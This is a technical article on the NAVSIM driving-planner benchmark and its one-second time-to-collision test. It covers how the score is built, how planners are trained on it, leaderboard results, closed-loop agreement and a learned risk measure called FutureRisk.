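A learned planner turns sensor data into the path a car should drive over the next few seconds. Developers often test such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that replays recorded traffic and scores each path from 0 to 1. The score includes a pass-or-fail TTC test, which a path fails if, at any point along it, the car would hit something within one second by keeping its speed and heading. Developers now also train planners on the score, and the best ones score higher than the human drivers in the recordings because they make more progress. They still fail the TTC test in roughly 3 to 8 percent of scenes.

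### Scoring a path against recorded traffic

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) was designed to replace a simpler test that measures the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. That test penalises a safe path merely for being different. On an older data set, planners that ignored the cameras and extrapolated the car's past movement scored among the best on it. The alternative is a full simulator, which must generate new sensor data wherever the car goes, and its images still differ from real ones.

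NAVSIM gives the planner up to 1.5 s of real camera and laser data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. The planner then chooses a path for the next 4 s and receives no new data during that time. A program drives a simulated car along the path and produces 41 states at intervals of 0.1 s, as *FlowR2A* (2026) describes. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does.

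Most recorded driving is too easy to be a useful test. A planner that kept the car's speed and heading constant scored 79 percent on the unfiltered recordings. Dauner and colleagues therefore removed the scenes in which this planner scored above 80 percent. They also removed those in which the human driver scored below 80 percent, to exclude labelling errors and scenes without an acceptable solution. The standard test has 12,146 scenes, on which the same planner scores about 21 percent.

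### The formula

The score is called PDMS, after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model, that uses it to choose its own paths. For one scene it is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

- **NC (no at-fault collision)** is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions do not count, such as those that happen while the car is standing still.
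- **DAC (drivable-area compliance)** is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- **EP (ego progress)** is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner estimates to be safely possible, up to a maximum of 1.
- **TTC** is 0 if the car fails the one-second test and 1 otherwise.
- **C (comfort)** checks acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, against fixed limits.

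The benchmark averages the scene scores and usually reports the result out of 100. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that multiplying the averages of the score's parts gives a different number.

A path that is perfect except for a TTC failure scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.58. A comfortable path that passes the TTC test but makes no progress also scores 0.58. A planner with perfect predictions of other road users could therefore never raise its score by failing the TTC test. A real planner's predictions are uncertain, and because progress and TTC have equal weights, one extra percentage point of progress offsets one extra percentage point in the probability of a TTC failure in its expected score.

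Dauner and colleagues took the weights from the rule-based planner and an earlier competition. The top three entries in their 2024 competition would have ranked in the same order if all three parts had been weighted equally.

### What the one-second test catches and misses

The TTC score is 1 by default and drops to 0 if, at any step of the 4 s simulation, the car would collide within a time limit when projected forward at constant velocity and heading. The original paper does not state the limit, but *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) gives it as one second. These definitions specify the projection only for the planner's own car.

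At a TTC of one second and a closing speed of 15 m/s, a car must brake at 7.5 m/s² to avoid a crash. At that closing speed, the cut-in limit in UN Regulation 157 is 1.6 s, so a path can pass the NAVSIM test even when the regulation would no longer require an automated car to avoid the crash.

The 4 s cutoff adds to the problem. Suppose a path ends at 15 m/s, 16.5 m behind a stationary car, without a collision and with TTC never below 1.1 s. The path can earn full marks, but the car would still have to brake at 6.8 m/s² to stop in time. Without braking, it would crash 1.1 s after the simulation ended.

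A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how serious a failure was. A car whose TTC dips to 0.95 s for a tenth of a second gets the same TTC score as one that spends three seconds at 0.3 s. For tests in a different simulator, *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score, TTC divided by one second and capped at 1. At their worst moments, the first car would score 0.95 and the second 0.3.

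Tailgating at matched speed also passes the TTC check, and the formula has no headway term to penalize it. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark gives little importance to the scene behind the car, because it does not count rear-end collisions into the planner's car as the planner's fault.

Replayed traffic causes errors in both directions. A driver who slowed to let the human merge will slow in the replay even if the planner's car doesn't merge. If the recorded driver had no reason to slow, the replayed car will continue into a gap that the planner's car has just entered, where a real driver might have slowed. The test therefore can't distinguish an ordinary merge, which depends on a little cooperation, from a reckless one.

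The test can also produce false alarms in bends, because it projects the car straight ahead. A car turning with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² moves 1.5 m away from that projection in one second. Where lanes run close together, the projected car can hit a vehicle that the real car would miss.

### Why the human drivers score 100

Human drivers have a TTC score of 100 in the standard test because of how its scenes were filtered. A TTC failure caps a scene's score at 0.58, and Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, so no human TTC failure could remain. The score is therefore not evidence that careful drivers keep their TTC above one second.

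Humans averaged 91 percent on the unfiltered recordings. Failing the TTC test lowers a scene's score by at least 42 points, so humans failed it in at most about 22 percent of scenes. The true share must be much lower, because slow progress and labelling errors also reduced the average. In the filtered test, humans scored 94.8, and slow progress explains practically all of the lost points.

The rule-based reference planner does worse, with a TTC score of 89.9 in the comparison that Xiong and colleagues reproduce. It fails in about one scene in ten even though it has a map and the exact positions of all road users. This is presumably because it has to forecast how the others will move, while the benchmark scores its path against how they actually moved. Learned planners that use only cameras now beat it on TTC by up to 8 points.

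Version 2 of the benchmark adds two multiplicative penalties, for driving in the wrong direction and for running a red light, and replaces the comfort component with lane keeping and two measures of comfort. According to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), TTC now has a weight of 5 out of 16, so a path that is perfect except for TTC scores 0.69. Under a new filter, if the human driver scored 0 on any component in a scene, the planner receives 1 for that component, whatever it did. *CLOVER* (2026) describes the filter's purpose as reducing false-positive penalties.

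The need for such a filter shows that a TTC below one second is not a reliable sign of a crash, because the drivers in these recordings were driving normally. It does not show that one second is too strict, because some of the human failures may come from misplaced boxes around vehicles or from the straight-ahead projection, which a lower limit would not correct, and others may be real close calls. Without a breakdown of the failures, it is unclear whether the limit or the measurement needs changing.

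The filter treats all these cases alike. If the human's TTC fell to 0.95 s and the planner's falls to 0.2 s, the planner still gets full marks for TTC. The planner may also drive too aggressively in scenes where the human did.

Version 2 scores are also hard to compare. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates results from before and after a correction to the filter. The benchmark has a harder set of scenes with a second stage, in which the planner starts from positions shifted away from the recorded ones and sees artificially rendered images. The best camera-based planner in the *TerraTransfer++* comparison scores 59.4 on that set, while *Adaptive-WAM* (Ang, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports 89.9 for a weaker planner on version 2.

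### How the test became a training signal

The NAVSIM program can score any path, including ones that nobody drove, so developers can label thousands of alternatives to the recorded human path for each training scene.

#### Predicting the parts of the score

Hydra-MDP, the planner that won the 2024 competition, chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 paths. Its network predicts the five parts of the score for each path, and the planner picks the path with the best predicted total. In local tests by Sima and colleagues, it scored 93.9 on TTC and 90.3 in total.

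*Centaur* adjusts this planner while it drives. It takes 100 of the candidate paths, groups them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the predicted scores in each group. Dividing by the total gives each direction a share p, and the planner's uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p·ln p

which is 0 if one direction has the whole score and 1.61 if all five are equal. The program then makes one small change to the network's weights to reduce this uncertainty, based on the last four frames. TTC rose from 93.9 to 98.0 and the total to 92.6. Three separately trained versions averaged a little less on the official leaderboard, 97.2 and 92.1. The method makes the planner more decisive, which helps when a dangerous path stands out from its neighbours, but it can't correct a confident mistake.

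Sima and colleagues also tried a conventional fallback, which replaced the planned path with one from a short list of safe paths whenever uncertainty was high. TTC scores rose to between 96.7 and 99.1, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to below 15, and the total score fell to about 65. A planner can evidently get a nearly perfect TTC score by hardly moving.

#### Reinforcement learning on the score

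In *Adaptive-WAM*, Ang and colleagues build a planner on a network that generates video, with path generators attached at six depths. The planner first learns to imitate human paths, then generates its own and learns by reinforcement, with each path's NAVSIM score as the reward. Reinforcement learning improved all six generators by about 4 to 5 points, and the best single version rose from 86.56 to 90.62.

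Ang and colleagues note that the rewards are often tied because many paths reach nearly the maximum. The TTC component contributes to these ties because a path with a minimum TTC of 1.1 s earns the same TTC reward as one with 6 s. It therefore does not train the planner to keep a wider margin. The graded TTC rewards used to train the merging and intersection agents did not have this flaw.

#### Choosing among candidates

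*FPD-Drive* (2026) generates 64 paths for each scene, predicts the five parts of the score for each, and follows the path with the highest predicted total. The standard version reaches a total score of 94.9, with a TTC score of 97.5. A larger version trained on more generated data reaches 95.5, with a TTC score of 97.4.

A simpler version of the planner scored 94.0 when its own network chose among the candidate paths and 96.7 when the real scoring program chose. A version that could see recorded images of the future scored 95.6 and 99.6, respectively. That version therefore almost always had a nearly perfect path available, and it lost most of its points by choosing the wrong one.

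The table compares these planners with the reference cases.

| Planner | TTC | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 50.0 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Rule-based reference planner | 89.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 93.9 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| *Centaur* | 98.0 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| *FPD-Drive*, larger version | 97.4 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| *TerraTransfer++* | 92.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Human driver | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

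As of October 2026, the two highest total scores among planners that work from sensor data are both 95.5. The highest TTC score among these planners is 98.0, shared by *Centaur* and one other planner. A planner with access to exact positions reached 99.1.

#### Equal totals, different driving

*TerraTransfer++* learned to drive without human examples, in a simulator where copies of the same network controlled all the cars. For each training scene, a teacher network proposed 16 paths, forecast the other road users' motion by assuming constant velocity, and kept the path that did best on collisions, TTC and progress. The camera-based planner then learned to reproduce that path.

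The resulting planner fails the TTC test in 7.8 percent of scenes, three times as often as the larger *FPD-Drive*, but makes up for it with faster progress. Faster progress is also why both planners score above the human drivers. A higher total score therefore does not mean that a planner drives more safely than a person, and all of these planners do worse than the human drivers on TTC.

The forecast of other vehicles' motion matters as well as the indicator. When the teacher forecast that motion with a standard car-following model instead of constant velocity, its score on the hard scenes of NAVSIM version 2 rose from 62.1 to 65.6.

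Small differences in the totals mean little, because retraining one planner from different random starting points changed its total by about half a point, more than the gap between many neighbouring entries. The total published for *TerraTransfer++* is also slightly higher than its published component scores allow. Its progress, TTC and comfort scores average 95.4, and collisions and departures from the road can only lower that. Some developers also use the test scenes to choose which version of their planner to report. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *S²Planner*, disclose that they did so and call their own score of 88.03 exploratory.

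### Agreement with closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, the planner keeps receiving new information and its errors can build up. Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners in such a simulator on 396 scenes, for 15 s each, with ten new plans a second. PDMS agreed better with the closed-loop results than an older score based on distance from the human path did, both overall and for each of the five types of planner. Replacing the recorded traffic with simulated drivers who react to the car made little difference.

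This is good evidence that PDMS improves on the distance measure, but weaker evidence that it measures safety. The closed-loop score has similar parts, including a TTC test, so both miss the same kinds of risk. The planners also ranged from very simple rules to trained networks, and a score can separate good planners from bad ones without ranking the good ones correctly. Dauner and colleagues caution that a high PDMS does not always mean a high closed-loop score.

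HUGSIM, a newer simulator, reconstructs real streets so that it can render camera images from wherever the car goes. *FPD-Drive* tests its planner there without further training and compares it with others. The closed-loop score combines safety, comfort and the share of the route completed.

| Planner | NAVSIM total | HUGSIM score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 32.7 |
| LTF | 83.8 | 23.7 |
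| DrivoR | 93.7 | 35.7 |
| DriveZero | 94.8 | 39.4 |
| *FPD-Drive* | 94.9 | 45.1 |

Planners with higher NAVSIM totals mostly do better in HUGSIM, except for LTF. The order at the top is less certain, because *TerraTransfer++* quotes 46.6 for DriveZero on the same number of scenes, which would put DriveZero ahead of *FPD-Drive*. Performance levels also differ greatly between the two benchmarks. A planner that loses only 5 points on NAVSIM's 4 s plans completes on average 55 percent of its routes in HUGSIM, where its actions affect what happens next.

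In some of HUGSIM's hardest scenes, other cars hit the planner's car whatever it does. Xiong and colleagues found that a car that accelerates straight ahead and never reacts scores 0.227 out of 1 there, higher than any planner that responds to traffic.

The second stage of version 2 also scores planners after a small deviation from the recorded position. The TTC score of the larger *FPD-Drive* falls from 99.3 at the recorded positions to 93.5 at the shifted ones, and that of *TerraTransfer++* falls from 98.4 to 87.2. Failures of the one-second test become 8 to 9 times as frequent, although the human filter may hide some of them.

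### A learned judge tied to a formula

A fixed limit of one second does not account for closing speed, and a purely learned measure can produce scores that conflict with physics. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a measure called FutureRisk, which rates a path a car has already driven, using the recorded movements of everyone nearby.

The calculation starts with a formula for the time a driver needs:

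required time = reaction time + closing speed / available braking + a margin for uncertainty

With invented values of 0.5 s for reaction time, 6 m/s² for braking and 0.2 s for the margin, the required time at a closing speed of 12 m/s is 2.7 s. The braking term is twice the one in the UN cut-in rule, because it lacks the factor of 2 found in DRAC. A neural network then adjusts the required time to the situation, but its typical value must stay between half and double the formula's result, or 1.35 to 5.4 s in this example.

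Another part of the network estimates how likely a critical event is to have happened by each moment of a 4 s window. A critical event is a collision, or braking and swerving harder than in 95 percent of comparable cases. The risk from one road user is roughly the probability that such an event comes sooner than the required time. A final correction can shift this risk, but only within bounds. A risk of 0.5 can move no further than 0.12 or 0.88. The risks R₁, R₂ and so on from all road users combine into

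R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…

Luo and colleagues trained the measure on about 5,000 scenes from DeepAccident, a data set with labelled collisions, and tested it on 1,656 others. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the measure assigns a higher risk to a scene with a collision than to one without.

| Measure | ROC area |
|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 |
| FutureRisk without the final correction | 0.764 |
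| FutureRisk with the formula's required time unchanged | 0.731 |
| Best version of TTC | 0.685 |
| GSSM, not retrained | 0.567 |

The formula and the learned estimate of critical events already beat TTC, and each learned adjustment improves the result slightly. GSSM did much better than TTC on the SHRP2 recordings but worse than TTC here. A measure learned from ordinary traffic therefore does not necessarily transfer to new kinds of data.

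An area of 0.793 is modest for this task, because FutureRisk receives the movements over the whole window, including any collision, and so recognises crashes after the fact rather than forecasting them. The training also had two aims that partly conflict. Without the training on critical events, the area rose to 0.821, but the risk score's correlation with how hard drivers had braked or swerved in scenes without a collision fell from 0.276 to 0.082.

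Luo and colleagues also rated four learned planners on 13 to 15 accident scenes each. FutureRisk and the collision rate ranked two of them in opposite orders because of a single scene, in which one planner's car avoided contact within the 4 s but came within 3.4 m of another vehicle while closing at about 4 m/s. Counting collisions misses this danger, but the one-second test would probably have caught it, since TTC was about 0.85 s. The example therefore shows a weakness of collision rates, not of TTC.

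FutureRisk has not replaced the TTC part of NAVSIM, but it would suit the benchmark in one respect. Its value rises with the number of road users, so Luo and colleagues compare planners only when the scene and traffic are the same, as they always are in NAVSIM. It would also distinguish planners that narrowly pass the TTC test from those that pass comfortably, which would reduce the number of ties. Using it as a training signal would be riskier, because a planner could learn to exploit the network's errors, which are harder to foresee than a formula's. However, the limits on the network's adjustments would keep those errors within known bounds.
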